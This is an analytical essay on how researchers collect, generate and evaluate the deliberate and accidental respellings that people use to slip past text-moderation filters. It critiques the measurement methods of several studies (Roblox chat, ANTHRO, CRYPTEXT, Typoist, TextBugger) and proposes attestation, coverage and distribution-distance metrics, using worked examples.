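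With so few altered messages, even a small error rate would matter. If the majority vote wrongly marked just 2 per cent of the unaltered toxic messages as altered, about 28 of the 121 would be mistakes. Agreement between the annotators would give some idea of this risk, but the researchers don't report it for the pilot. In the otome study, two annotators agreed well on which posts were toxic, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). That figure doesn't cover the later step of sorting words into slang, abbreviations and substitutions.

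Asking writers directly would avoid some of the guesswork. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* comes closest, with a survey of 627 people in Britain who had posted on TikTok. Of these, 12.8 per cent said the platform had removed something they posted, and 14.1 per cent suspected it of showing their posts to fewer people. About a third had posted swear words. The published results don't include the share of users who respell words, so they don't show how common respellings such as "droogs" for "drugs" are.

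The survey suggests why people might respell words that no filter blocks. Nonbinary respondents agreed more strongly than men that TikTok's algorithm censors posts about social justice, yet none of them reported having such a post removed. The researchers think beliefs like this come partly from what other users say and from what people do or don't see on the platform. If users choose which words to disguise based on such beliefs, a collection of respelled words will show what they believe the filter blocks, which may be quite different from what it actually blocks. Self-reports also contain errors. Six straight respondents said TikTok had removed content that some people may find offensive, but also said they had never posted any.

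### What users do after a filter blocks them

In the Roblox study, Kaushik and colleagues could watch users respond to a filter because the platform replaces blocked text with hash signs that everyone in the game can see. They recorded 336 hours of public chat in four popular games, each in two age settings, and used text-recognition software to turn the video into 2,040,839 lines from 105,214 users. About 4.3 per cent of the lines were at least partly masked.

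To study evasion, the researchers considered users with at least seven masked messages and selected some from each game, including people whose messages the filter masked almost every time and people whose messages it masked less often. They read these users' messages until they stopped finding new techniques, after 94 users. This is a good way to compile a list of techniques, but it doesn't produce meaningful percentages, and the researchers don't give any. These users split messages, misspelled blocked words, and used code words, digits or symbols. They also reworded blocked messages, for instance by reordering a sentence, and tried one version after another to see what got through.

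Spreading a message over several lines was the most frequent technique in the material reviewed. It needs no altered spelling, so a character-level test can miss it. A classifier that reads one message at a time will often miss it too, even if it handles spellings like "stup1d" well.

Later attempts also depended on earlier ones. In one exchange, after the filter masked a word, the user tried an abbreviation, complained about the masking, and then sent the word in pieces. Average-case tests that alter each message independently leave out this trial and error. The published examples show adaptation only within a single conversation. The recording software rejoined the games every hour and spent a week on each game and age setting, so the study can't show whether successful spellings spread to other users or how long they last.

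The hash signs also hide any respellings the filter caught, because Roblox masks text before it appears. The respellings visible in the recording are therefore mostly ones that got past the filter. Someone who trained a classifier on them would get useful examples of what this filter misses, but couldn't tell how many attempts it had stopped.

### Spellings lost before anyone counts them

Zhang and colleagues describe their percentages as lower bounds because they looked for altered words only in posts that their classifiers had marked as toxic. The classifiers found 80 per cent of toxic posts on Weibo and 78 per cent on Reddit. The toxic Weibo posts they missed often contained substitutions by sound or abbreviated insults, both of which the researchers wanted to count.

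The size of the effect depends on how much harder altered posts are to find. Let *a* be the true share of toxic posts that contain an altered word, *r*ₐ the share of those posts that reach the sample, and *r*ᵤ the share of unaltered toxic posts that do. The share the researchers observe is then

$$\frac{a\,r_a}{a\,r_a + (1-a)\,r_u}$$

Suppose that 10 per cent of toxic posts contain an altered word, and that a classifier finds half of those and 83 per cent of the others, or 80 per cent overall. The observed share is about 6 per cent. (The 10 per cent and the half are invented.)

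Platform moderation can instead raise the figure. If a filter or a moderator removes half of the plain insults but only a tenth of the altered ones, the same formula turns 10 per cent into 17. Zhang and colleagues excluded posts marked as deleted or removed, so their data may have this bias too. Their "lower bound" makes sense for toxic posts that were still online, but it may not hold for everything people wrote. A company replacing its filter needs the figure for everything people wrote, because the new filter will also receive the plain insults that the old one used to remove.

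The method of extracting toxic words also loses some altered spellings. For each toxic post, the language model wrote a short reason for its decision, and the researchers kept only words that appeared in both the reason and the post. If the post contained "stup1d" but the model wrote "stupid" in its reason, the researchers would keep neither spelling.

For English, they also kept only runs of two or more letters of the alphabet. Applying that rule to some altered spellings shows which kinds it hides:

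| Spelling in the post | What the rule keeps |
|---|---|
| stoopid | stoopid |
| stuipd | stuipd |
| diiirty | diiirty |
| stup1d | stup |
| d1rty | rty |
| st\*pid | st, pid |
| s.t.u.p.i.d | nothing |
| dirtу (the last letter is Cyrillic) | dirt |

Respellings that use only ordinary letters stay intact, but those with digits, symbols or homoglyphs turn into fragments or, in the last case, into a different English word. Anyone who later sorts the word list is unlikely to recognise "rty" as an altered "dirty". The rule therefore hides the kinds of English spelling that the substituted-character category should contain.

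Adding about 30 hidden spellings to the Reddit list would raise its share to Weibo's 5 per cent. About seven of the Reddit entries are emoji, which contain no letters, and this is some evidence that the rule was less strict in practice. Unless the software converted the emoji into their names, some entries must have reached the list by another route. The difference between Weibo and Reddit may well be real, but the 0.33 per cent figure is too doubtful to use as an estimate of how often English speakers substitute characters.

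The Roblox study has a similar weakness in its text recognition. Kaushik and colleagues checked the software's output against two hours of chat that they had transcribed by hand. They counted a line as recovered if the two versions were at least 80 per cent similar, measured as twice the number of matching characters divided by the combined length of both versions. If the software read "that was a stup1d idea" as "that was a stupid idea", 21 of the 22 characters would match and the line would count as recovered, with a score of 95 per cent. The software recovered 92 per cent of lines, but this doesn't show how many altered spellings it preserved.

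The recovered lines were 97.4 per cent similar to the originals on average, or about one wrong character in 39. People who alter a word often change only one character, so the software's mistakes can look just like their respellings. The study gives "CHAT5" as an example of a digit used for a letter, but the same line also contains "SCRE2ENSHOTTED". A writer would have little reason to put a 2 there, so the software may have produced both digits.

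The researchers then removed lines that were more than 85 per cent similar to another line, because the same message appears in many frames of a video. If they measured similarity in the same way, two lines of equal length that differ in one character count as duplicates once they are seven characters long. "democrats" and "dem0crats" would count as duplicates, but "stupid" and "stup1d" would not. However, the lines probably still included the sender's name, since the researchers replaced names only after this step, and a shared name could make even the shorter pair count as duplicates. The filter could therefore remove cases where a user resends a message with one character changed, which is the behaviour the study set out to find. The published examples include repeated attempts, so the filter didn't remove all such cases, and those it did remove would mainly have been the ones with the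 smallest changes.

A platform's own staff could avoid many of these losses by sampling messages before the filter acts and storing the exact characters. But if one post in 330 contains a deliberate alteration, they would have to label more than 125,000 posts to find 384 altered ones, and they would still miss most respellings of any particular word. Researchers who want many spellings of the same word therefore tend to start with the word and search a large corpus for strings that sound like it.

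## Building a generator from human writing

In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le and colleagues collected respellings from human writing with a method called ANTHRO. They pooled more than 18 million sentences from nine datasets of hate speech, sensitive search queries and other offensive text, where they expected many respellings. ANTHRO splits the sentences into words, gives each word a code for its sound, and groups words with the same code. To find respellings of "dirty", it looks up the words stored under its code and discards those whose spelling differs too much. This produced over 600,000 perturbations without anyone having to guess which changes people make.

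### A code for sound

The code is based on Soundex, which dates from 1918 and matches English-language surnames despite differences in spelling. Soundex keeps a word's first letter, drops any later vowels (along with h, w and y), merges repeated letters and turns the remaining consonants into digits. Consonants that sound alike share a digit, so d and t both become 3. A Soundex code is always four characters long, with zeros added if necessary. *Advanced normalization*, a tutorial on comparing texts by computer, gives the example of the surname Birnbaum, whose code, B651, correctly matches it with Barenboim but also wrongly matches it with Brumble.

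Soundex has two weaknesses when applied to online writing. It doesn't treat look-alike characters as letters, so "n0t" gets a different code from "not". It also requires only the first letter to match exactly, so words that sound quite different can share a code. Le and colleagues' version, SOUNDEX++, treats a look-alike as the letter it resembles, for example "@" as "a". It also keeps the first *k* + 1 characters of a word and turns only the rest into digits, so raising *k* makes more of the start of the word have to match.

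With *k* at 1, the code for "dirty" starts with its first two letters, DI. The r becomes 6, the t becomes 3, the y is dropped and a zero is added at the end, which gives DI630. "Dirrrty" has the same code because its three r's merge into one 6. The code for "Democrats" starts with DE, and the next four consonants become 5, 2, 6 and 3, which gives DE5263. The code stops there, so the final s has no effect. "DemokRATs" has the same code because c and k share a digit.

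Le and colleagues illustrate the method with two sentences, "the demokRATs are dirrrty" and "the democrats arre not dirty". Together they produce this table:

| Code | Spellings stored under it |
|---|---|
| TH000 | the |
| DE5263 | democrats, demokRATs |
| AR000 | are, arre |
| DI630 | dirty, dirrrty |
| NO300 | not |

Programmers call this a hash table. It leads straight from a code to its spellings, so the program has to read the 18 million sentences only once. For a word *w*, the search then returns

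$$G(w) = \{\,v \in H_k[S(w,k)] : \mathrm{Lev}(w,v) \le d\,\}$$

where *S* is the code, *H*ₖ is the table for level *k*, Lev is the edit distance, and *d* is the largest distance allowed. In the paper's example, searching for "democrats" with *d* at 1 returns "democrats" and "demokRATs". Changing c to k uses up the one permitted edit, so the distance must ignore capital letters, although the table keeps them. "Dirrrty" has two extra letters, so *d* must be at least 2 to find it.

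### Choosing *k* and *d*

Raising *k* or lowering *d* removes more false matches but also loses more genuine respellings. Le and colleagues plotted this trade-off for one word, "president", and chose *k* = 1 and *d* = 1 for their attack. Their later database, *CRYPTEXT*, uses *k* = 1 and *d* = 3 by default. The table below applies both settings, and a looser one, to some strings that a search for "dirty" might encounter. The codes follow the standard Soundex digits.

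| String | Edits from "dirty" | Code at *k* = 1 | Found at *k* = 1, *d* = 1 | Found at *k* = 1, *d* = 3 | Found at *k* = 0, *d* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dirrty | 1 | DI630 | yes | yes | yes |
| dirrrty | 2 | DI630 | no | yes | yes |
| durty | 1 | DU630 | no | no | yes |
| drity | 2 | DR300 | no | no | yes |
| diry | 1 | DI600 | no | no | no |
| dirt | 1 | DI630 | yes | yes | yes |
| dart | 2 | DA630 | no | no | yes |

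The strictest setting excludes "dirrrty", the paper's example, but keeps "dirt", a different word. Loosening *k* adds "durty" but also "dart". No setting finds "diry", because the missing t changes the code. Swapping two consonants also changes the code, so a search for "democrats" can't find "demorcats" however large *d* is.

SOUNDEX++ may group some letters differently from Soundex. Le and colleagues give its code for "republicans" as RE4425, which contains no 1, although p and b both become 1 in Soundex. It is also unclear how SOUNDEX++ handles a look-alike character that can stand for either of two letters. The papers give "1" as a substitute for "l". If SOUNDEX++ always converts "1" to "l", "d1rty" becomes "dlrty", and a search for "dirty" at *k* = 1 will miss it.

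The method also misses some respellings that Wang and colleagues found in real messages, such as "nite" for "night". Soundex works from letters, so it gives the silent g in "night" a digit, and the two words get different codes. "Stu pid" is missed because each entry in the table is a single string, and the space splits the word into two entries. ANTHRO doesn't specify in advance which changes people make, but it is limited to respellings that are still one word with nearly the same consonants in the same order.

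### Why sound and spelling don't guarantee meaning

Le and colleagues wanted strings that keep the original word's meaning, but they had no automatic way to compare the meanings of a word and a misspelling. They describe the sound code and the edit distance as a rough substitute. This works well for "demokRATs", which hardly anyone could read as another word, but less well when ordinary words have similar consonants. "Democrat" has the same code as "democrats" and is one edit away, so even the strict setting returns it. At *CRYPTEXT*'s default setting, "democratic" and "Democritus", the name of a Greek philosopher, also qualify.

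The problem is worse for short words, because three edits can replace most of their letters. "They", "thy" and "thou" all share a code with "the" and are within two edits of it. The published search rule doesn't remove dictionary words, so a program that replaces "the" with a random search result could insert "they" into the test text, though people don't write "they" as a spelling of "the". A classifier that changes its answer after such a replacement may just be classifying a different sentence.

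Removing every result that appears in a dictionary would also delete respellings that happen to be real words, such as "spicy chicken", which stands for "rubbish" on Weibo. It would be safer for a tester to read a sample of the sentences containing each string and keep those where the writer clearly meant the original word. Allowing fewer edits for short words would leave fewer sentences to read.

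The table stores only spellings, so reading the sentences might also give some idea of why people wrote the string. "Dirrty", for example, is the title of a 2002 song by Christina Aguilera, and many people who typed it were probably writing about the song. Others may have wanted emphasis or held a key down too long. A spelling found in a corpus of abusive comments therefore wasn't necessarily an attempt to evade a filter.

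### *CRYPTEXT* and its sources

Le and colleagues turned this method into a searchable database. *CRYPTEXT* holds more than 2 million distinct strings under more than 400,000 sound codes, an average of about five per code. These totals include correctly spelled words. Besides altering texts, the system lets people look up a word's stored spellings and track how often each appears on Reddit over time.

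The database was meant to keep growing. A program collected recent tweets through Twitter's public feed and added any new spellings, while the Reddit function relied on Pushshift, an outside archive of Reddit posts. Neither source is open to researchers on the old terms. In 2023 Twitter (now X) began closing its academic access programme and set the price of its enterprise service at $42,000 a month, according to Murtfeldt, Paik and colleagues in *RIP Twitter API* (2024). In April 2026 X replaced its $200 plan with charges based on use, according to Duong (2026) in *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*. That would suit a tester looking up a few words, but a program that collects tweets continuously would keep running up charges.

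Pushshift is now open only to moderators whom Reddit has approved. In *A System for Dynamically Tracking Content Moderation on Reddit*, Baker and Kadiyala (2026) say that such restrictions have made outside archives practically unusable for research. They have released software that collects posts through Reddit's official interface as people publish them and records what moderators do. The software could supply new spellings to a database like *CRYPTEXT*, including some from posts that moderators later delete, but it can't recover posts that disappeared before collection began.

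Le and colleagues also put a demonstration of *CRYPTEXT* online. If it is still available, readers could check how current the database is by looking up a respelling that became common after 2023. Without that check, it is safer to treat the database as a record of older spellings. Such a record is still useful for testing but may miss the ways people have adapted to newer filters.

### From a list to a distribution

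A list of spellings people have used is enough for a worst-case test, but an average-case test also requires data on how often they use each one. *CRYPTEXT* records frequency in its Reddit function but ignores it when choosing replacements. *IndicDetect* (2026), which tests detectors of machine-written text in Hindi, Telugu and Tamil, also ignores frequency. It chooses from a dictionary of common misspellings and gives every misspelling of a word the same chance.

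The quantity a tester needs is *P*(form | word), the probability that someone who means a given word will write it in a given form. Suppose a tester finds 1,000 places where the writer meant "dirty". In 970 of them the spelling is standard, and the other 30 contain six respellings. The table shows the invented counts and three ways to choose among the altered forms:

| Spelling | Count | Uniform | From counts | Smoothed |
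|---|---|---|---|---|
| dirrty | 12 | 16.7% | 40.0% | 35.7% |
| durty | 8 | 16.7% | 26.7% | 24.3% |
| d1rty | 5 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 15.7% |
| diiirty | 3 | 16.7% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| dirrrty | 1 | 16.7% | 3.3% | 4.3% |
| dirti | 1 | 16.7% | 3.3% | 4.3% |
| Four spellings not yet seen, together | 0 | 0% | 0% | 5.7% |

If a classifier recognises every spelling except "dirrrty" and "dirti", its error rate on altered words is 33 per cent when the test uses each altered spelling equally often, and 6.7 per cent when it samples them in proportion to their counts. Across all 1,000 uses, including the standard spelling, the error rate is 0.2 per cent. A buyer could reasonably reject the classifier at 33 per cent and accept it at 0.2 per cent.

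The counts give zero probability to any spelling that doesn't appear in the sample, though people will certainly write new ones. Smoothing fixes this by adding a small number α to every count:

$$P(\text{form}\mid\text{word, altered}) = \frac{c(\text{form}) + \alpha}{N + \alpha V}$$

Here *c* is the count for the form, *N* is the total number of altered uses, and *V* is the number of forms the tester allows. The table uses α = 0.5, *N* = 30 and *V* = 10, so each unseen form gets 0.5/35, or about 1.4 per cent. A standard check is the Good–Turing estimate, in which the total probability of unseen forms is roughly the number of forms seen exactly once divided by *N*. That gives 2/30, or 6.7 per cent, fairly close to the 5.7 per cent in the table.

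The formula requires a list of unseen forms, which the corpus can't supply. Rules designed by researchers can generate candidates such as "dirtyy" and "d!rty", while the corpus determines how much weight they get. At the rate in the example, a rare word that appears 100 times would be altered in only about three of those uses, too few for a reliable estimate. A tester can instead count kinds of change, such as repeated vowels or digits used for "i", across many words and apply those rates to the rare word.

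False matches do more damage when a sampler weights candidates by how often they occur. Under uniform sampling, "dirt" would be chosen as a respelling of "dirty" one time in seven. But "dirt" is a common word in its own right, and if it occurred 400 times in the corpus, a weighted sampler would choose it 93 per cent of the time. A tester who wants frequencies therefore has to remove false matches much more carefully than one who only wants a list.

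Counting writers is also better than counting occurrences. If ten of the twelve uses of "dirrty" came from one account, only three people used it, and "durty" would be the most common respelling, used by eight of 21 writers. Counts from ANTHRO's corpus of largely offensive text would probably overstate how often people respell words in ordinary comments.

### Simulating a typist

Some altered spellings are accidents, and a generator can produce these by modelling how people type. In *Simulating Errors in Touchscreen Typing*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built a simulated phone user called Typoist. It tries to type a given phrase by moving a finger over a keyboard and choosing when to look at the keys and when to check the text. They trained it by trial and error, with a score that rewards accuracy and penalises time.

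Typoist simulates a user who makes errors for three reasons. In a slip, the user's finger lands on the wrong key, taps twice or presses two keys in the wrong order. In a lapse, the user forgets to type a letter, with probability 1 − e^(−*kt*), where *t* is the time since the user last checked the text and *k* (unrelated to ANTHRO's *k*) sets how forgetful the user is. In a mistake, the user misreads the screen, for example by overlooking a typing error when checking the text. A user who notices an error can go back and correct it.

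Shi and colleagues compared the simulation with data from several groups of people copying set phrases. Each cell gives the error rate for people, then for the simulation, in per cent:

| Group | Extra letter | Missing letter | Wrong letter | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young adults, no corrections | 0.25 / 0.36 | 0.17 / 0.16 | 3.47 / 2.50 | 0.07 / 0.10 |
| Older adults, no corrections | 4.60 / 0.48 | 10.80 / 10.12 | 5.80 / 4.82 | 0.00 / 0.22 |
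| People with Parkinson's, no corrections | 6.63 / 2.75 | 1.13 / 2.24 | 12.38 / 12.90 | 0.69 / 0.67 |
| Phone users who could correct errors | 0.97 / 0.02 | 0.94 / 0.06 | 1.78 / 6.38 | 0.08 / 0.01 |

The simulation puts the four kinds of error in the right order for each of the first three groups. Some of this agreement comes from the researchers adjusting its settings to fit each group. For young adults, its rate for extra letters is more than one standard deviation from the human figure (0.36 against 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.08), although the researchers say that all its error rates for this group fall within one.

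The last row is the most relevant to online comments, since people can usually correct a comment before posting it. In that row, the simulation leaves more than three times as many wrong letters as people do, and hardly any extra or missing ones. It also has only simple autocorrection and no word prediction, and both features change the errors that end up in real messages. For now, its output isn't a good substitute for a sample of human typing errors.

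The human figures are also useful for checking Li and colleagues' claim that people often swap letters when typing quickly. Among the phone users in the last row, wrong letters were about 22 times as common as swaps. Swaps may be more common on a physical keyboard, where two hands can get out of step, but a tester who weights swaps and wrong letters equally isn't imitating people who type on phones.

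*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) uses a much simpler generator, which makes typing errors based on the keyboard layouts of different languages. Neither kind of program is likely to produce "d1rty". Typoist's goal is always to type the phrase correctly, so it doesn't deliberately replace letters with digits.

### Separating accidents from choices

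The chance of a typing error depends on where the keys are and how long the word is, but not on what the word means. People who respell words deliberately pick the ones that matter and want readers to recognise the result. They also keep the change when they reread the message, whereas people who notice a typing error often fix it. A single model fitted to both kinds of change would put deliberate respellings into harmless words and too few into insults.

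A sampler can keep the two apart and add them together:

$$P(\text{form}\mid w) = a_w\,P_{\text{slip}}(\text{form}\mid w) + b_w\,P_{\text{choice}}(\text{form}\mid w)$$

For each word *w*, the generator produces an accidental error with probability *a*, a deliberate change with probability *b*, and the standard spelling otherwise. Typing studies can supply the data on accidents, because the researchers know which word each participant was trying to type. Data on deliberate changes has to come from posts, where someone must infer the intended word. Keeping the two separate also makes the generator easier to update, since a new filter may change what people write on purpose but won't change the keyboard layout.

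Typing data can also help estimate how many of the misspellings in the posts are deliberate. On a standard English keyboard, u and o are on either side of i, so slips should turn "dirty" into "durty" and "dorty" about equally often. If a corpus contains eight uses of "durty" and one of "dorty", most of the eight were probably deliberate. This can't identify which ones, but a sampler only needs the rate.

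### Generators trained on pairs

A program can learn from pairs of original and altered text, rather than from word-by-word counts of spellings, and then alter words it has never seen. What it learns depends on who altered the text. *KeySense* (2026), a system for typing on a tablet with all ten fingers resting on the screen, started with pairs from people. Eight volunteers typed 1,752 words chosen by the researchers, who then compared the results with the intended words. The researchers also measured how far fingers landed from the right key and counted which nearby letters a resting finger tended to add. They smoothed those counts, much as in the "dirty" example, and generated 146,331 new pairs.

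The errors in those pairs are similar in kind to the volunteers' errors, but the number of errors per word is different. The researchers wanted to train a program to correct both easy and hard cases, so they kept sampling until the pairs were spread about evenly over the possible edit distances. For words of up to six letters, about a third of the pairs have no errors, a third have one and a third have two. That mix may be sensible for training a corrector, but an average-case test using these pairs would measure performance on the mix the researchers chose, rather than on errors as often as people make them.

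Other pairs come from rules. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) disguises Korean sentences with a set of rules and uses the resulting pairs to train models that recognise or restore the text. A generator trained on the same pairs would learn to imitate the rules. Even if its output looked more varied than the rules' output, it would contain no new evidence about what Korean speakers write.

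In *Harder to Defend*, Kang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained generators of this kind for Chinese. They adapted four small language models using a dataset that pairs toxic expressions with disguised versions, with one model for each kind of change: characters that sound alike, characters in a different order, a mixture of traditional and simplified script, and emoji in place of words. People checked that the results were understandable, kept the harmful meaning and showed the intended kind of change. These checks provide little evidence about whether anyone else writes that way.

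The generators run last, after another model has made the toxic text less direct. Seven detectors missed an average of 68.4 per cent of the toxic texts before the spelling changes and 69.5 per cent afterwards, though two of the seven missed slightly fewer. The rewording had already removed many of the obvious words, so this result doesn't show how much the same spelling changes would hide a plain insult.

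The average also gives each of the four kinds of change equal weight. In Wang and colleagues' sample, people replaced words by sound about nine times as often as they swapped characters. That ratio is uncertain, but equal weights are also a guess. With a separate generator for each kind of change, a tester can replace the equal weights with observed frequencies without retraining.

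## Measuring the gap between invented and observed alterations

To measure how closely a generator's output resembles what people write, testers usually search for the generated spellings in a large collection of human text, whether the generator applies rules or draws on mined spellings. This takes little work, but the result depends heavily on the word list, the corpus and the version of the generator, and it doesn't show how often people use each spelling.

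### Attestation rate and coverage

The tester first fixes a list of words so that nobody can later pick words that favor a particular generator. Each generator then produces every form it can of each word. The tester sets how many people must have used a form for it to be considered attested, then counts the forms that qualify.

Let *G*(*w*) be the set of distinct forms that a generator produces for the word *w*, and *A*ₜ the set of strings that at least *t* people used in the corpus. Then

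$$\text{attestation rate} = \frac{\sum_w |G(w)\cap A_t|}{\sum_w |G(w)|}$$

Coverage starts from the human side. If *H*ₜ(*w*) is the set of respellings that at least *t* people used for *w*, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_w |G(w)\cap H_t(w)|}{\sum_w |H_t(w)|}$$

A generator can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If it only turns "stupid" into "stoopid", its attestation rate is 100 per cent, but it covers almost none of the respellings people use. A generator that produces every possible string of six letters covers every six-letter respelling, but most of its roughly 309 million strings are gibberish.

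Attestation is much easier to measure than coverage, because a program only has to search for strings. To measure coverage, someone has to find the respellings that no generator proposed and confirm what their writers meant. However, the string search also counts ordinary words as attested respellings. Le and colleagues list "dub" for "dumb" and "garage" for "garbage" among TextBugger's outputs. Any large corpus contains "dub" and "garage", but hardly anyone writes "garage" to mean "garbage".

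### The published comparison

In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le and colleagues made this comparison for ANTHRO and three rule-based attacks. They used two corpora:

| Generator | Attested in news comments | Rate | Attested on Reddit | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 11,000 of 152,000 | 7.1% | 126 of 244 | 51.6% |
| VIPER | 25 of 19,000 | 0.13% | 1 of 31 | 3.2% |
| DeepWordBug | 51 of 19,000 | 0.27% | 0 of 31 | 0% |
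| ANTHRO | 16,000 of 29,000 | 55.7% | 266 of 323 | 82.4% |

For the news column, each generator altered more than 3,000 offensive words, and the researchers searched for the altered spellings in 34 million comments from online news sites. A spelling seems to have counted as found if it appeared at least once. The Reddit column covers only five very common offensive words, and a spelling counted only if at least 50 different commenters had used it in an archive of more than five billion comments.

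The two rates for a generator aren't comparable, because the word list, the corpus and the threshold all differ between the columns. TextBugger scores seven times as high on Reddit, even though the threshold there is much stricter. The Reddit archive is about 150 times as large, and people have had many more chances to misspell five common insults than an obscure one. Much of TextBugger's low score on news comments may therefore come from rare words, which have few respellings of any kind in 34 million comments.

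The table also weights every possible form equally, but TextBugger keeps only the spelling that hurts the classifier's performance most. The share of attested spellings in the texts it produces could therefore be higher or lower than 7.1 per cent. A tester can measure this share by running the attack and counting how many of the spellings it used are attested.

### How much of ANTHRO's lead is built in

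ANTHRO mines all its spellings from a corpus of human writing, so its attestation rate would have been 100 per cent if Le and colleagues had searched that same corpus. They appear to have avoided this for the news comments, since elsewhere in the paper they describe a corpus of 34 million news comments that doesn't overlap with the mined texts. But 12.7 million of the 18.3 million mined texts were also comments on online news, so the test favours spellings from that setting. About two million of the mined texts came from Reddit, and the Reddit archive may well contain some of them.

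Even so, 44 per cent of ANTHRO's forms did not appear in the 34 million news comments, although people had written all of them elsewhere. TextBugger's 7.1 per cent is therefore better judged against ANTHRO's 55.7 per cent than against 100. If forms that people use were equally likely to appear in the comments whichever generator produced them, about 13 per cent of TextBugger's forms would be ones that people use (7.1 divided by 55.7). That assumption is doubtful, but the calculation shows how far a limited corpus can lower the figure.

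Capital letters could distort the comparison in ANTHRO's favour. ANTHRO stores "President" and "PRESIDENT" as separate forms of "president", and its search rule also returns the standard spelling. Le and colleagues don't say whether they removed these forms before counting. In the worst case, three ordinary versions of each of 3,000 words would make up 9,000 of the 16,000 attested forms. Without them, ANTHRO's rate would be 35 per cent (7,000 of 20,000). That is still five times TextBugger's rate, but TextBugger would then have produced more attested forms than ANTHRO.

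Even without this correction, the counts of attested forms are much closer than the percentages. TextBugger produced about 11,000 attested forms and ANTHRO about 16,000. TextBugger's rate is low mainly because it made about 50 forms of each word, while ANTHRO made about ten. The difference in rates matters to someone who uses the output directly, because most of TextBugger's spellings will be ones that few people use, but it matters less to someone who can discard the unattested forms.

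Neither count gives coverage, because the table doesn't show how many respellings of the 3,000 words the news comments contain. Biologists face a similar problem when they can't count every animal in a lake, and a method of theirs would give a rough answer here. If two generators find *n*₁ and *n*₂ attested respellings, and *m* of these are the same, the total number is roughly

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

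Le and colleagues don't report the overlap. If it were 8,000, the estimated total would be about 22,000, and TextBugger would cover half of the respellings and ANTHRO 73 per cent. If it were 4,000, the estimated total would be 44,000, and TextBugger would cover 25 per cent and ANTHRO 36 per cent. The formula assumes that the two generators find forms independently. Both probably find the simplest respellings most easily, which makes the estimated total too small and the coverage too high.

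### The versions behind the near-zero rates

The figures for DeepWordBug and VIPER come from narrow versions of those attacks. The published code of OpenAttack, the toolkit the researchers used, confirms that its default DeepWordBug replaces letters with homoglyphs. It picks one letter of a word at random and takes the substitute from a fixed table with one entry per letter. The total is 31 forms because the five words tested on Reddit have 32 letters between them, but one of them is an "m", which the table replaces with itself.

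One of these forms counts as attested only if people used the exact character in the table and changed nothing else in the word. The table replaces "t", for example, with a typewriter-style letter that Unicode provides for mathematics. It replaces "i" with the Cyrillic letter that looks the same, so "stup1d" would not count. A rate near zero is therefore unsurprising, and it is weak evidence of how often people use look-alike characters in general.

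The original DeepWordBug would give a different result. Its four operations can turn "stupid" into 337 different strings with a single change: 176 by insertion, 150 by substitution, six by deletion and five by swapping neighbouring letters. OpenAttack's default version can make six. The 337 include "stupd" and "stuipd", which people type, so at least some would be attested.

VIPER's total is also 31, which suggests that the researchers counted only single-letter changes, although VIPER can alter several letters at once. With one accented version of each letter, "stupid" alone has 63 possible altered forms, because each of its six letters can change or stay the same (2⁶ − 1).

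People do use look-alike characters (homoglyphs), though the news comments contain few of the ones tested. Cooper, Blanco and Surdeanu (2025), in *The Lies Characters Tell*, took 1,000 tweets from a collection of offensive tweets containing homoglyphs and matched each altered word with its standard spelling. They found 2,433 altered forms of 982 words. In 172 of these forms, every character was a homoglyph. OpenAttack's version can't produce such a form for a word of two or more letters. Homoglyphs new to the larger collection appeared every year from 2009 to 2022, so a fixed table goes out of date. Every tweet in the collection contains a homoglyph, so these figures don't show how common homoglyphs are on Twitter.

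### From distinct forms to frequencies

Attestation and coverage count a spelling that 50 people used the same as one that 50,000 people used. Data from Instagram show how misleading this can be. In April 2012 the platform restricted hashtags that promoted eating disorders, and users responded by changing the spelling of the tags. Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017), in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, studied 2.4 million posts containing 17 such tags or any of their 672 variants, and grouped the variants by edit distance:

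| Edits from the original tag | Distinct variants | Share of posts with such a variant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 253 | 41.1% |
| 2 | 221 | 2.07% |
| 3 | 108 | 9.60% |
| 4 | 50 | 10.4% |

There are 221 variants with two edits and 50 with four, but the two-edit variants appear in only a fifth as many posts. A generator that drew all the variants equally often would get these proportions badly wrong, even though every spelling it produced appears in real posts. Some of the variants weren't disguises, such as an ordinary plural that is among the three most common variants with a single edit.

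A standard way to compare frequencies is the total variation distance. Let *P*(*v*) be the share of human respellings of a word that take the form *v*, and *Q*(*v*) the generator's share. The distance is half the sum of the differences:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v |P(v)-Q(v)|$$

It is 0 if the generator matches human frequencies exactly and 1 if the two have no form in common. Suppose that people have respelled "stupid" 100 times in a corpus, in six ways, and that a rule produces ten forms with equal probability. (All the counts are invented.)

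| Form | Human count | Human share | Rule's share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stoopid | 36 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |
| stuuupid | 24 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| stup1d | 18 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| stupd | 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| stuipd | 8 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| stupod | 4 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Six unattested forms, together | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The differences add up to 1.36, so the distance is 0.68. The rule has an attestation rate of 40 per cent and covers four of the six human forms, or 67 per cent. But those four forms account for only 40 of the 100 human uses.

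The distance also limits how wrong an average-case test can be. If a tester puts each form into the same sentence, the classifier's error rates under the rule and under human frequencies can't differ by more than the distance. With a distance of 0.68, a classifier that errs on 10 per cent of the rule's output might err on up to 78 per cent of human respellings. The real difference will usually be much smaller, but the tester can't rule out the larger one from this test.

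Two generators with the same attestation rate can be at quite different distances from human writing. Suppose that each produces five forms with equal probability, including one unattested form, "stupjd":

| Generator | Attested forms it produces | Attestation rate | Coverage | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stoopid, stuuupid, stup1d, stupd | 80% | 67% | 0.32 |
| B | stup1d, stupd, stuipd, stupod | 80% | 67% | 0.60 |

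Generator A, unlike B, produces the two most common human forms. Changing B's weights wouldn't help, because 60 per cent of human uses take forms that B can't produce, so its distance can't fall below 0.60. A closer match requires adding "stoopid" or "stuuupid" to the forms B can produce.

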